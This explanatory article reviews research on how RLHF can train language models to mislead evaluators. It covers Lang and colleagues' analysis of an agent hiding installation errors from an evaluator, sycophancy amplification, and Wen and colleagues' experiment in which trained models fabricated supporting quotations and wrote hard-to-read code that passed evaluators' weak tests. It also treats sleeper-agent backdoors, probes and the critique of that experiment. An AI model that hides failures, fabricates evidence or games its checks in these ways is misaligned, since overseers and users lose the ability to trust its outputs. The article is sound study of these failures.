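The best policy is to try installing CUDA and leave any errors visible, but RLHF favors a policy that hides them. A visible failure leaves the agent with a total of −4. A hidden failure leaves it with −5, but the evaluator sees a log that could also mean the agent stopped at 1 point, so it assigns the average of the two totals, −2. Hiding a failure therefore raises the evaluator's estimate by 2 points but lowers the true total by 1. When Lang and colleagues trained a policy on the preferences of a simulated evaluator with these beliefs, the policy learned to hide errors.

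The evaluator in this example is already suspicious, but with these numbers, RLHF favours the trick unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure.

A more suspicious evaluator can cause the opposite problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The agent should install the driver and stop, which has a true value of 1. But because the evaluator suspects a hidden failure, stopping has an apparent value of −4.4. RLHF therefore trains the agent to try CUDA with errors visible, which has a true value of −2.5. This is called overjustification, because the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail in order to show that it is hiding nothing.

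Lang and colleagues also gave the learning algorithm exact information about what the evaluator could see and believe. It then found the best policy in three of four test cases where standard RLHF had chosen a worse one, though they attribute one of the three to luck. It failed in the error-hiding case because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not error messages were switched off, so the algorithm cannot infer from the evaluator's preferences how they value the two outcomes separately.

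### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, perfect optimisation, and logs determined entirely by what happened. It also assumes that the evaluator weighs possible explanations by probability, more carefully than real people do, and that the evaluator's beliefs stay fixed while the policy changes. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the policy behaved would allow for its misleading behaviour, so apparent value would equal true value on average. Lang and colleagues consider such an evaluator unrealistic, but the result suggests that evaluators who learn how a model behaves may become harder to mislead.

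The theorem covers missing information. It does not model time limits or lack of expertise, though a rater who has the whole text but too little time to read it is in a similar position.

It also compares the RLHF policy with the best possible policy, while the experiments on human evaluators compare a model before and after training. This difference matters in the selection example. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0, the average overestimation error is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. With the blind spot, that share rose from 12% to 13% and approval rose from 52% to 75%. By the definitions, the trained model therefore shows deceptive inflation relative to the starting model, even though its accuracy rose by 27 points.

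For answers that are either right or wrong, the equation is another form of the earlier identity for the approval rate. If accuracy does not change, a rise in approval must come from evaluators accepting more wrong answers, rejecting fewer correct ones, or both.

### When raters prefer agreement

The selection example assumed a blind spot. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traced one from the raters' preferences to the policy's behaviour. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief.

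Their analysis starts from the ideal solution to the RLHF objective given earlier, the score minus a penalty with weight $\beta$. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. For any behaviour, let $g$ be 1 if an answer shows it and 0 if not. Training changes how often the behaviour occurs by

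$$\frac{\text{Cov}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta}}$$

with both quantities taken over the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive when answers that show the behaviour have above-average values of $e^{r/\beta}$. Selection by an evaluator follows the same rule, with the chance of acceptance in place of $e^{r/\beta}$. Subtly wrong answers became more common in the example because the evaluator accepted 80% of them, against 52% of answers overall.

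Under weak optimisation (a large $\beta$), sycophancy on a given question increases when answers that agree with the user's false belief have a higher average reward than answers that correct it. Under strong optimisation, a few answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction that the averages predict. The size of the change also depends on the starting model. If that model already corrects the user almost every time, training has few sycophantic answers to amplify.

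The condition on the preference data concerns pairs in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Let $P$ be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. The bias is the average over such pairs of

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P}$$

If human choices fit the standard reward-model formula and there is enough data, this average equals the gap in average reward between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct them. Gentle training then increases sycophancy exactly when the bias is positive.

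Raters can choose the agreeing answer most of the time without creating a positive bias. Suppose they choose it with 60% probability in nine pairs out of ten, and with 1% probability in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is absurd. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds of choosing it are about −0.09, because the near-certain rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences. Training would then slightly reduce sycophancy.

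Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because it seems more supportive or because they share the user's false belief. They therefore expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote a question also rates the answers, but they have not tested this.

The researchers tested whether public reward models score answers higher for agreeing with a user's mistake. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply, and for each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had the higher average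 reward and fell on those where correction did.

The reward models scored corrections higher on most questions, and stronger optimisation made answers to those questions more truthful. But over the full set of questions, the model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the model it started from. The tests do not show that rater bias caused the reward models' scores, because the researchers did not measure bias in the underlying human comparisons.

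### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. On questions where the user's belief is false, the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with it. For a single question, the penalty is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing answers and $m_0$ the same average over correcting answers. If training would not have increased sycophancy, the penalty is zero. Otherwise it is just large enough to keep agreement at the starting model's level. Among all policies that meet this limit, the resulting one stays closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. A developer could also use one penalty for all such questions, which would be much cheaper to compute.

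The researchers proved these properties but did not train a model with the correction. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when the reward model picked the best of several answers. Whether the researchers' smaller adjustment preserves more of RLHF's benefits is untested.

The correction depends on knowing during training that the user's belief is false and that the answer endorses it. Developers can build questions around known falsehoods, but detecting endorsement is harder, because an answer can support a belief by leaving things out. A detector that consistently missed such answers would have its own blind spot, and training with it would favour them. Subtle errors in general are even harder to penalise, because that requires a detector that can recognise them, and the evaluator in the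 selection example accepted them as often as correct answers.

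## The experiment in which training raised acceptance of wrong answers and code

A mathematical model can explain why training might favour errors that evaluators miss, but only an experiment with people can show that it happens. In one such experiment, Wen and colleagues trained two small language models with a standard RLHF procedure and paid people to judge outputs from before and after the training.

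The researchers were looking for an effect they called "U-Sophistry", or unintended sophistry, in which a model becomes better at convincing people of wrong answers although its developers did nothing to induce this. "Unintended" refers to the developers' intentions and implies nothing about what the model wants or knows.

Earlier experiments had not shown this effect, for one of two reasons. In some, the model learned to exploit an automatic score without fooling anyone. One summarisation model, for example, raised its score by writing summaries that people could barely read. In others, the model might well have misled people, but the researchers had set out to make it do so. One group prompted a model to deceive readers subtly, and another trained a "sleeper agent" to write vulnerable code whenever a planted trigger appeared. Wen and colleagues call this second kind intended sophistry.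 Sophistry counts as unintended only if the reward, the training examples and the prompts are all ordinary.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question whether the experiment's setup was ordinary. Their critique in ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the training software cut most reading passages too short for the questions to be answered from them, and that accuracy rose in a re-run with full passages and a newer model.

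### Two tasks and three training rewards

The first task was to answer multiple-choice questions from *QuALITY* (2021), a collection of questions about long passages from science fiction stories, magazine articles and other nonfiction. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. Each question originally had four options, and three to five people with no time limit determined the correct one. Wen and colleagues kept only the correct option and the wrong option that had received the most votes. The model had to choose one and argue for it. Its answer counted as correct if it chose the right option, even if the argument was poor.

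In the second task, the model wrote Python programs to solve problems from a benchmark called APPS. The problems came with 34 unit tests each on average, and each test checked whether the program gave the right output for a particular input. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

Both models had 7 billion parameters. For question answering, the researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 to imitate 531 example answers with arguments. For programming, they trained DeepSeek-Coder to imitate correct solutions to 2,148 problems. They then trained these starting models with proximal policy optimization, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, using three different rewards.

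The two rewards for question answering came from reward models. The task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 judgments of answers and their arguments, made by people who had no time limit. The general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two models and choose the one they prefer. Users choose for their own purposes, but developers widely use their votes to compare models.

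For programming, there were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the researchers designed a substitute. In a pilot study, evaluators had often checked a program by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, without difficult inputs such as very large numbers. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two simplest unit tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those that the starting model's programs passed most often.

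The researchers later found a correlation of 0.59 between this reward and their evaluators' verdicts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other and 0.49 with the results of the full test suite. Two simple tests therefore predicted a person's verdict almost as well as another person's verdict did, and better than actual correctness did.

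That makes the two tests a reasonable stand-in for human checking, but the programming reward used no human ratings. A reward model trained on real verdicts might have learned other habits of evaluators, including a preference for code they can follow. The two-test reward ignores readability, so this part of the experiment may exaggerate how hard to read programs would become after training on real ratings.

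### What the evaluators did

For question answering, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through the freelance platform Upwork. Each practised on ten arguments. They then dismissed people with very low accuracy, particularly anyone who seemed to agree with the model automatically, which left 35. For programming, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python. They dismissed those who submitted text that looked like ChatGPT's or wrote careless tests, which left ten.

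Evaluators had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own inputs. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training, and none of them judged the same question twice. The study took 150 hours of human work.

The sample contained 250 questions from each dataset. On 200 of them, the starting and trained models were either both right or both wrong, with the two cases balanced. On the other 50, only one model was right. The researchers reweighted the results so that the approval rate, the evaluation error rate and correctness reflected an ordinary mix of questions. Each false positive rate covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is probably based on about 100 questions.

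Evaluators recorded their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Anything above 50% counted as approval, so 50% ("unsure") counted as rejection. If an evaluator was 50% confident in one wrong answer and 75% confident in another, the first counted as a rejection and the second as a false positive. The rule was the same before and after training, so it cannot produce a rise by itself, but it can make a small shift in confidence look like a change of verdict.

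The pay scheme also affected these confidence ratings. Each question paid $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise. In programming, a correct verdict paid $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%, while a wrong one paid $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%. Choosing "unsure" paid $2. An evaluator with no idea whether a program worked could expect an average of $5 from guessing with full confidence, $3 from guessing at 75%, and $2 from choosing "unsure". The researchers had wanted to discourage "unsure", and they warn against treating the ratings as true probabilities.

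### Approval rose but correctness did not

In all three settings, evaluators approved more of the trained model's outputs, made more mistakes about them, and accepted more of the wrong ones.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programs, two-test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluation error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
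| False positive rate, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Rise in false positive rate | 24.1 points | 23.5 points | 18.3 points |

Correctness fell by 1.8 points with the Chatbot Arena reward and changed little in the other two settings.

In the abstract of the version published at the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference, Wen and colleagues report that false positive rates rose by "24.1%" and "18.3%". These are percentage points. Relative to their starting values, the rates rose by 59% and 62%.

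The starting model is the same in both question-answering columns, but its false positive rate is 41.0% in one and 46.7% in the other. The rates can differ because each covers only the questions that both the starting model and that column's trained model got wrong. With about 100 questions, chance would typically move the difference between two such rates by around seven points, so rises of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

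The published figures also make it possible to work out where the extra approval came from. Adding the approval rate to the evaluation error rate counts every correct answer once and every accepted wrong answer twice, so:

share of answers that are wrong but accepted = (approval rate + evaluation error rate − share correct) / 2

With the Chatbot Arena reward, the three terms changed by +9.4, +7.4 and −1.8 points. The share of answers that were wrong but accepted therefore rose by 9.3 points, while the share that were correct and accepted rose by only 0.1 points. Almost all of the apparent improvement came from evaluators accepting more wrong answers.

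Correctness stayed flat in programming, as in the other two settings. Accepted wrong programs rose by about 14 points, while accepted correct ones hardly changed. With the task-specific reward, accepted wrong answers rose by about 11 points and accepted correct answers fell by about 5, so training had made evaluators worse at recognising both right and wrong answers.

### Close to guessing before training

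Even before any RLHF, the evaluators were wrong 41 to 43% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from judging answers to two-option questions by coin toss. This is unsurprising given that they had three minutes for a passage that takes about 15 minutes to read.

The ICLR Blogposts critique puts the accuracy of the question-answering model at about 52% before training with the Chatbot Arena reward and 50% after. When half the answers are correct, the evaluation error rate determines how much more often evaluators accept correct answers than wrong ones:

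acceptance rate of correct answers − false positive rate = 1 − (2 × evaluation error rate)

Training reduced this gap from about 18 points to 4 with the Chatbot Arena reward, and from about 14 points to −17 with the task-specific reward. The negative gap means that evaluators accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones.

The students evaluating programs had a lower error rate before training, 31.3%, but most of the programs were wrong. The critique puts the starting model's accuracy at around 35%, so someone who rejected every program without reading it would have been wrong about 35% of the time. The students did only slightly better than that before training and clearly worse after it, when their error rate was 45.7%.

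These low starting points limit what the experiment can show about evaluators in general. It tested people who could barely check the answers and so had to rely on how convincing an answer sounded or whether a few tests passed. Someone who had read the whole passage might not be swayed by the same argument. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the evaluators' ability and recommend studying both weaker and stronger evaluators.

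However, evaluators who gave up and guessed would have been wrong on about 50% of the questions. Their error rate was 58.5%, so something about the answers must have pushed them towards the wrong verdict. Their situation is also not unusual. Wen and colleagues point out that much public feedback on models comes from anonymous, untrained users who spend perhaps a minute on a comparison.

### Were the evaluators careless or unusually gullible?

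A few credulous evaluators could have produced the averages, so the researchers compared each evaluator's error rate on the two models' outputs. The error rate was higher on the trained model's outputs for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the Chatbot Arena reward, and 90% in programming. In a paired t-test, the probability of an average difference this large if training had no real effect was 0.003 in each question-answering setting and 0.049 in programming.

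The programming result is weaker because it comes from only ten students. Nine of them made more errors after training, but the p-value of 0.049 is just below the conventional threshold of 0.05, and a different group of students could plausibly have pushed it above. The ten had also passed a screening for carefulness, which probably made them harder to fool than typical evaluators, although they were still students working on difficult contest problems.

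Evaluators made more mistakes with the trained model's outputs even though they put in at least as much effort. On the questions, they used the full three minutes for both models. On the programs, they spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's outputs and 540 on those from before training, and they wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

These averages are close to the 600-second limit, so many evaluators must have nearly run out of time. The researchers tested only one time limit for each task, so the results don't show whether an extra ten minutes would have removed most of the difference.

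Evaluators also became more confident in wrong answers. On the questions, they rated more of the trained model's wrong answers at 100%, so the rise in false positives did not come only from people moving from "unsure" to 75%. In programming, most of the increase was in ratings of 75%. The researchers suspect that the students knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs, even though the pay scheme rewarded them for doing so.

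### A comparison model trained on correctness

If the flaws in the training rewards caused the effect, a reward without those flaws should not produce it. Wen and colleagues therefore trained more models directly on the gold labels. The question-answering model was rewarded only for choosing the right option, and the programming model only for passing every unit test. People then judged these models' outputs on 160 of the original 250 questions.

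Correctness improved on both tasks, which suggests that the researchers' training code could make a model more accurate when it was rewarded for accuracy. Approval rose slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards.

This comparison is more informative for programming than for question answering. Both programming rewards came from unit tests and differed only in whether a program had to pass two easy tests or all of them, so the smaller rise in false positives can be attributed to more complete testing. Evaluators' confidence also matched the programs' correctness better after training with all the tests.

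In question answering, the two kinds of reward also differed in that the reward models scored both the argument and the chosen option, while the correctness reward scored only the option. The model trained on correctness was therefore not rewarded for arguing well, and its explanations were generally unconvincing. Evaluators often chose "unsure", which counted as rejection. Its lower false positive rate could therefore come from weak arguments rather than a more accurate reward. A fairer comparison would have used a reward that also scored arguments but gave credit only to sound ones.

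### A real quotation in support of a wrong answer

Wen and colleagues read the outputs alongside the evaluators' written reasons to see how the trained models misled people. In question answering, they found that the arguments from after training differed from the earlier ones in three ways.

Both models invented evidence, but the starting model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while evaluators found the trained model's more believable. The trained model was also better at selecting real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong option. It usually defended the same option throughout, whereas the starting model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed easily. The starting model's reasoning contained obvious fallacies, while the trained model's fallacies were subtler and followed an apparently logical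 chain.

One question was what redirecting funds could do in connection with open-access journals, which are free to read. The options were that it could improve the publications overall or that it would bring publishers more money. Both models wrongly chose the second. The starting model argued in general terms that publishers would no longer need to charge readers, could spend their money on other things, and might attract more authors.

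The trained model's answer used statistics instead. One quotation described a study that found open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy and $16 billion to the American one. Another gave an estimate, attributed to a different group of researchers, that Australia's economy would gain $25.8 million a year. The evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics "in the article" as the reason.

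Wen and colleagues use this case to illustrate fabricated statistics, but the first quotation is almost entirely genuine. It matches a passage in Peter Suber's book *Open Access*, which *QuALITY* lists among its sources. The second quotation appears to be invented, because at that point the book gives a different Australian result, that the benefits of open access were 51 times its costs. An evaluator who looked up the first quotation and found it in the text might reasonably have trusted the second.

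Neither quotation supports the chosen answer, since a gain for a national economy is not extra income for publishers. The book discusses redirecting funds several pages later, in a part the model may never have received because its inputs were shortened. The evaluator could have noticed that the quotations were irrelevant by comparing them with the chosen answer, without reading the whole passage. This was one of the few checks possible in three minutes, but the evaluator missed the problem.

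The example also shows why it helped to compare only questions that both models got wrong. Each question had two options, so both models must have chosen the same wrong one. Whatever made evaluators accept it more often after training must have been in the argument.

### Code that passed the evaluators' own tests

In programming, the researchers again describe three patterns. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first one. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (named pieces of code that each do one job) and more possible routes through the code. Finally, they contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list and crashing.

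One problem involved a list of 1s and −1s. The program receives pairs of positions in the list, each marking the ends of a stretch. For each pair, it must print 1 if some rearrangement of the list would make the numbers in that stretch add up to zero, and 0 if not.

The starting model sorted the list and put its rule in a short function called "check". The function used only the first and last numbers in the stretch, which is not enough. Its clear layout helped evaluators find the mistake. The trained model wrote no helper functions and kept a running total inside nested loops. Evaluators could not easily follow this program, so they relied on tests, and it passed all the ones they wrote. Yet it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program, which evaluators had rejected.

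Working through the two programs by hand shows that the approved one gets a simple case wrong. For the list 1, −1 and the stretch that covers both numbers, the correct output is 1 because the numbers already add up to zero. The rejected program prints 1, but the approved program prints 0, as it does for every stretch that reaches the end of the list.

One of the simplest tests with a "yes" answer would therefore have shown that the program was wrong. Either the evaluators never tried such a case or they did not notice the wrong output. The tangled code left them dependent on their tests, which were weak, and a better tester would have rejected the program within a minute.

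The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to anticipate the tests people write, since it never saw the evaluators' tests in training. A simpler explanation also fits the result. The reward favoured programs that handled the simplest inputs, and people tend to test simple inputs, so those programs would often pass the evaluators' tests too. The training would still have done harm, but the model would not have needed to learn how evaluators think.

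Matching by question is also less effective for programs than for two-option questions, because two wrong programs for the same problem can fail in very different ways. One may crash immediately, while the other fails only on unusual inputs. Training on two simple tests removes many of the crashes and leaves the errors that are harder to find, as in the selection example. Some of the rise from 29.6% to 47.9% may come from programs failing on fewer inputs rather than from their faults being better hidden.

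In two of the printed examples, the trained model's program passed more of the benchmark's tests than the starting model's did (44.7% against 34.2%, and 26.8% against none). In two others, including the one above, it passed fewer. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples do not show which result is more common. Comparing the average share of tests that wrong programs passed before and after training would be more informative, because the gold label marks a program wrong whether it fails one test or all of them.

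### A probe that worked on a planted backdoor

A tool that examines a model's internal activity might detect misleading outputs even if people reading them cannot. Researchers at Anthropic had reported such a tool, called a probe, for the sleeper agent trained to write vulnerable code. They asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, pairing the question once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and used the difference in its internal activity between the two cases to define a direction. They then measured how far the model's activity during other outputs pointed in that direction.

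This probe had an AUROC of 99.3%. Given one output in which the sleeper agent misbehaved and one in which it did not, the probe would rank them correctly 99.3% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%.

Wen and colleagues tested whether a similar probe could pick out the incorrect programs from their own trained programming model. They added a small neural network to improve the probe, tried many settings and reported the best score, which favours the probe. It still did little or no better than chance on this model, while it worked well on the sleeper agent.

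The probe's failure does not mean that the model was hiding knowledge of the errors. The sleeper agent's developers had trained it to switch between two behaviors when it saw a trigger, which gave a probe a distinct internal change to find. Wen and colleagues' model had no trigger. It also solved only a minority of the problems, so it may often have had no knowledge of an error for the probe to detect.

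Wen and colleagues conclude more narrowly that a method's success at detecting deliberately planted misbehaviour is poor evidence that it will catch misleading outputs produced by ordinary training. This conclusion holds whether or not the model could tell that its programs were wrong.

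## The dispute over whether the training setup caused the result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had meant to extend the experiment by using AI feedback in place of human feedback. They first ran the code that Wen and colleagues had published, and the models they trained gave the same letter as the answer to almost every question. They found that this happened because the code was cutting off most of each passage before the model could read it.

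They posted their findings on an internet forum on 1 December 2025. A version followed in the 2026 blog track of ICLR, the conference that had published the original paper. They argue that much of the result may come from faults in the training setup that developers using RLHF would normally avoid.

### Stories cut to their opening

The *QuALITY* passages average about 5,000 tokens, but the code limited the policy's input to 482. Wen and colleagues had to shorten many passages because their model, Llama 2, accepts at most 4,096 tokens, but it could have taken 8.5 times as much text as they allowed. Llama 3.1, which accepts 128,000 tokens, had come out a couple of months before their paper.

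Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to estimate how many questions the model could still answer. They gave GPT-4o the full passage, the shortened one, the question and both options, and asked whether the shortened text settled the answer unambiguously. GPT-4o judged the shortened text insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. With the full passage, it chose the right option 95% and 92% of the time, so it understood the material fairly well. But "unambiguously" is a strict standard, because the opening of a story can make one option more likely without settling the answer.

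A model that answered every settled question correctly and guessed at random on the rest would be right on about 56% of the training questions (11.4% plus half of 88.6%). The starting model was already right on about 52%, so it could gain only about 4 percentage points by reading more carefully.

The reward models had even less information. When they scored the policy's answers, they received the question, the two options and the argument, but no part of the passage. The task-specific reward model was also trained on human judgments without the passages those judgments concerned. The general reward model was trained on ordinary Chatbot Arena prompts and answers, so the missing passage was a problem only when it scored the policy's answers.

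One of the questions asked whether the Belphins, characters in a science fiction story, are robots or an alien race. They are robots, but both the starting model and the trained model chose "an alien race", and the trained model's selected quotations persuaded the evaluator. A reward model that cannot see the story must give an argument for "an alien race" the same score whatever the story reveals about the Belphins. It also cannot penalize an invented quotation that looks like a real one.

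Such a reward could still favour correct answers indirectly if true claims were easier to argue convincingly. But that would only work if the policy knew which option was true, and it usually couldn't. The two faults made each other worse. The policy had little chance of being right more often and faced no direct penalty for being wrong, so it could raise its score mainly by arguing better.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports a more recent experiment, in which models were rewarded only for how far they shifted a listener's belief, regardless of whether their claims were true. In one test with a stubborn listener, a model went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps.

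### A model that nearly always chose the same letter

Chandna and colleagues ran the original code with the Chatbot Arena reward and reproduced the training pattern that Wen and colleagues had reported, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

The models they trained this way chose a single letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. If the correct answers are split evenly between A and B, such a model can be right at most 52% of the time. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues published chose B for 88.5% of the questions, and its developers had not known this.

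This changes what "correctness did not improve" means, because in these runs the policy had almost stopped choosing between the options and was learning to defend a fixed answer letter. The reward took no account of the story, so nothing in it encouraged the policy to do otherwise. The critics do not report whether the trained model used in the human evaluation had the same habit, but it came from the same code and the same kind of starting model.

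Wen and colleagues trained a comparison model on gold labels, and it became more accurate. This does not show that the model saw the whole passage, because a model could improve somewhat by using the opening of the passage or clues in the wording of the answer options.

### Problem statements and programs cut short

The programming task had similar limits, with milder consequences. The code cut problem descriptions off at 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues' summary says this affected about 35% of prompts, while their detailed analysis says roughly 30%, and they don't explain the difference. The policy may have been missing part of the task in those cases, and Chandna and colleagues suggest that it might have responded by writing more complicated programs to cover conditions that the visible text did not specify.

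The training setup also limited the policy's own output to 384 tokens, and some of the benchmark's sample solutions are longer than that. A program cut off by the limit will usually fail its tests and earn no reward, so the limit favours short, dense code. This might explain why the trained model wrote fewer helper functions, which Wen and colleagues counted as one of the ways it misled evaluators.

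The length limits explain the result as a whole much less well. The programming reward came from running the program on two tests, so persuasive writing could not raise it. The two-test reward was weak, but Wen and colleagues had described it openly. Evaluators' false positive rate rose much less for the comparison model that had to pass every test. Both models probably trained under the same length limits, in which case the limits cannot account for the difference between them.

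The critics did not retrain the programming model, and they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if the cuts accounted for most of the effect in this setting.

### The re-run with full stories

For question answering, Chandna and colleagues trained a new model with the Chatbot Arena reward and made several changes at once. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters as the policy because Llama 2 could not take inputs that long. They also had the policy write out its reasoning before choosing an option, whereas the original model chose first and argued for its choice afterwards.

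Training with the same kind of reward raised the new model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original, accuracy went from about 52% to about 50%, and training had appeared to make the model more persuasive but not more accurate. The new model also divided its answers fairly evenly between the two letters.

The size of that gain is harder to interpret. The critics' appendix reports a rise from 36% to 70%. Random guessing would score 50%, so a score of 36% probably means that many responses contained no usable answer. According to the appendix, the model often reached its length limit before giving an answer early in training, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish. Even the 49% is low for a model that can read the whole story, and the critics attribute it to the starting model's limited preparation. A better-prepared model would have had less room to improve.

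Besides changing the order of reasoning and answer, the new prompts told the policy that an external checker would compare its quotations with the story and mark each one as verified or unverified. They also told the reward model not to trust unverified quotations, and to score according to whether the answer and the argument were correct. Chandna and colleagues took this design from an earlier study of AI debate. Such a checker would have marked the invented sentence about Australia's economy in the open-access example as unverified before it reached the reward model.

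A developer who cared about accuracy might well take these sensible precautions. But because of them, the re-run compares a poorly informed reward model with one that had the text, a quotation checker and instructions to look for errors. Many reward models in real use have the text but not the checker or the instructions.

### Putting the cuts back

The critics also ran an ablation test to separate the effect of the missing text from that of the other changes. They kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts but shortened the policy's passages again and withheld the story from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance.

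| | Policy sees a shortened story, reward model sees none | Both see the full story |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, answer before reasoning | Reward rises, accuracy falls slightly | Not run, because many stories are too long for Llama 2 |
| Llama 3.1, reasoning before answer, new prompts | Accuracy stays near 50% | Accuracy rises from 49% to 72% |

The bottom row is the most informative comparison because only access to the story changed. It is good evidence that the missing text prevented accuracy from improving. The critics did not test the new model and the new prompts separately because each run took about three days on eight A100 processors and they had a small academic budget.

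Chandna and colleagues also conclude from the ablation that reward hacking was "already absent" even with the cuts restored. They define reward hacking here as the training reward rising while correctness falls, whereas Wen and colleagues require only that correctness not improve as the reward rises. If the reward rose in the ablation while accuracy stayed near 50%, the run meets Wen and colleagues' definition.

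Correctness fell by only 1.8 points in the original experiment. A decline that small could easily fail to appear in a new run with a different model, so its absence is weak evidence that anything important changed.

The critics' definition also conflicts with their explanation. They write that the reward hacking in the original training runs was "entirely due" to the missing text. Yet the ablation was missing the same text and, by their definition, showed no reward hacking, which would mean that the model or the prompts also mattered. Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which, and argue that the result is fragile in either case. That is a fair point about the 1.8-point decline, but it doesn't show that evaluators would have found the ablation model's wrong answers easy to reject.

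### The reply from Wen and colleagues

The critics contacted the original researchers before publishing, but the two groups could not agree. The forum version of the critique includes a reply that the blog-track version leaves out.

In their reply, Wen and colleagues say the missing information was a deliberate simulation of flawed supervision. The reward model does not see the article because it stands in for people who have too little time to check every answer against a long text. The first author also told the critics that human judges in an earlier debate study did not have access to the whole story. Wen and colleagues also note that popular training software, including the library they used, commonly shortens long inputs. They grant that the leading AI companies can probably afford to train on long inputs but expect that many other companies cannot.

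The comparison with hurried people is only partly convincing. A person with three minutes and the passage can look up one quotation, so inventing a quotation carries some risk that is absent when a reward model judges without the passage. The judges in the earlier debate study also had help that this reward model lacked, such as opposing arguments and a tool that verified quotations. The original paper says the judgments behind the task-specific reward model came from people with no time limit, which fits poorly with the idea that the model was meant to imitate hurried people.

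The mismatch also helps Wen and colleagues in one respect. The human evaluators had the passage, which the reward model lacked, so a trick that worked on the reward model might not have worked on them, but the trained model's arguments still misled them. The reply uses this difference between the reward model and the evaluators to argue that misleading people was an unintended result.

The shortened inputs are harder to defend. Training software may well cut long text by default, but a developer would normally notice if the model could not answer most of the questions and kept choosing the same letter. Models that accept long inputs have become common since Llama 2, so this fault is now easy to avoid. But some evaluators still see only part of the relevant material. Someone who reads a short log of an AI agent's work is in the situation that Lang and colleagues analysed mathematically, and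 the question-answering experiment may be better understood as a test of that situation than as a test of RLHF in general.

### Whether the paper disclosed the missing passages

The critics object that the paper by Wen and colleagues never mentions these features of the setup, which suggests to them that the features were bugs. But an appendix table in the paper lists the inputs for each stage of training. For the task-specific reward model, it lists the question, the answer options, and an answer with its argument, but not the passage. A careful reader could therefore have worked out that this reward model was not given the passage.

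The same table describes the rest of the setup poorly. It lists only the question and the options as the policy's input, although the code also gave the policy the beginning of the passage. A reader could reasonably have taken the omission as shorthand, particularly since the main text says the task includes a long passage. The table also describes the Chatbot Arena data used to train the general reward model, but doesn't mention that this model later scored answers about stories that weren't in its input.

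Neither the table nor the main text mentions the 482-token limit or the limits in programming. The paper also doesn't explain that withholding the story was meant to imitate hurried reviewers, which would have been an important part of the design. The charge of non-disclosure therefore holds for the shortened inputs and the reasoning behind the setup, but only partly for the passage withheld from the reward model.

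### Intended, unintended or accidental

The two groups also disagree about whether the sophistry in the experiment was unintended. Wen and colleagues classed an earlier study as intended sophistry because its researchers designed flawed rewards that steered a model towards known kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery. Chandna and colleagues argue that a reward assigned without access to the facts is just as artificial, so Wen and colleagues' experiment should also be classed as intended.

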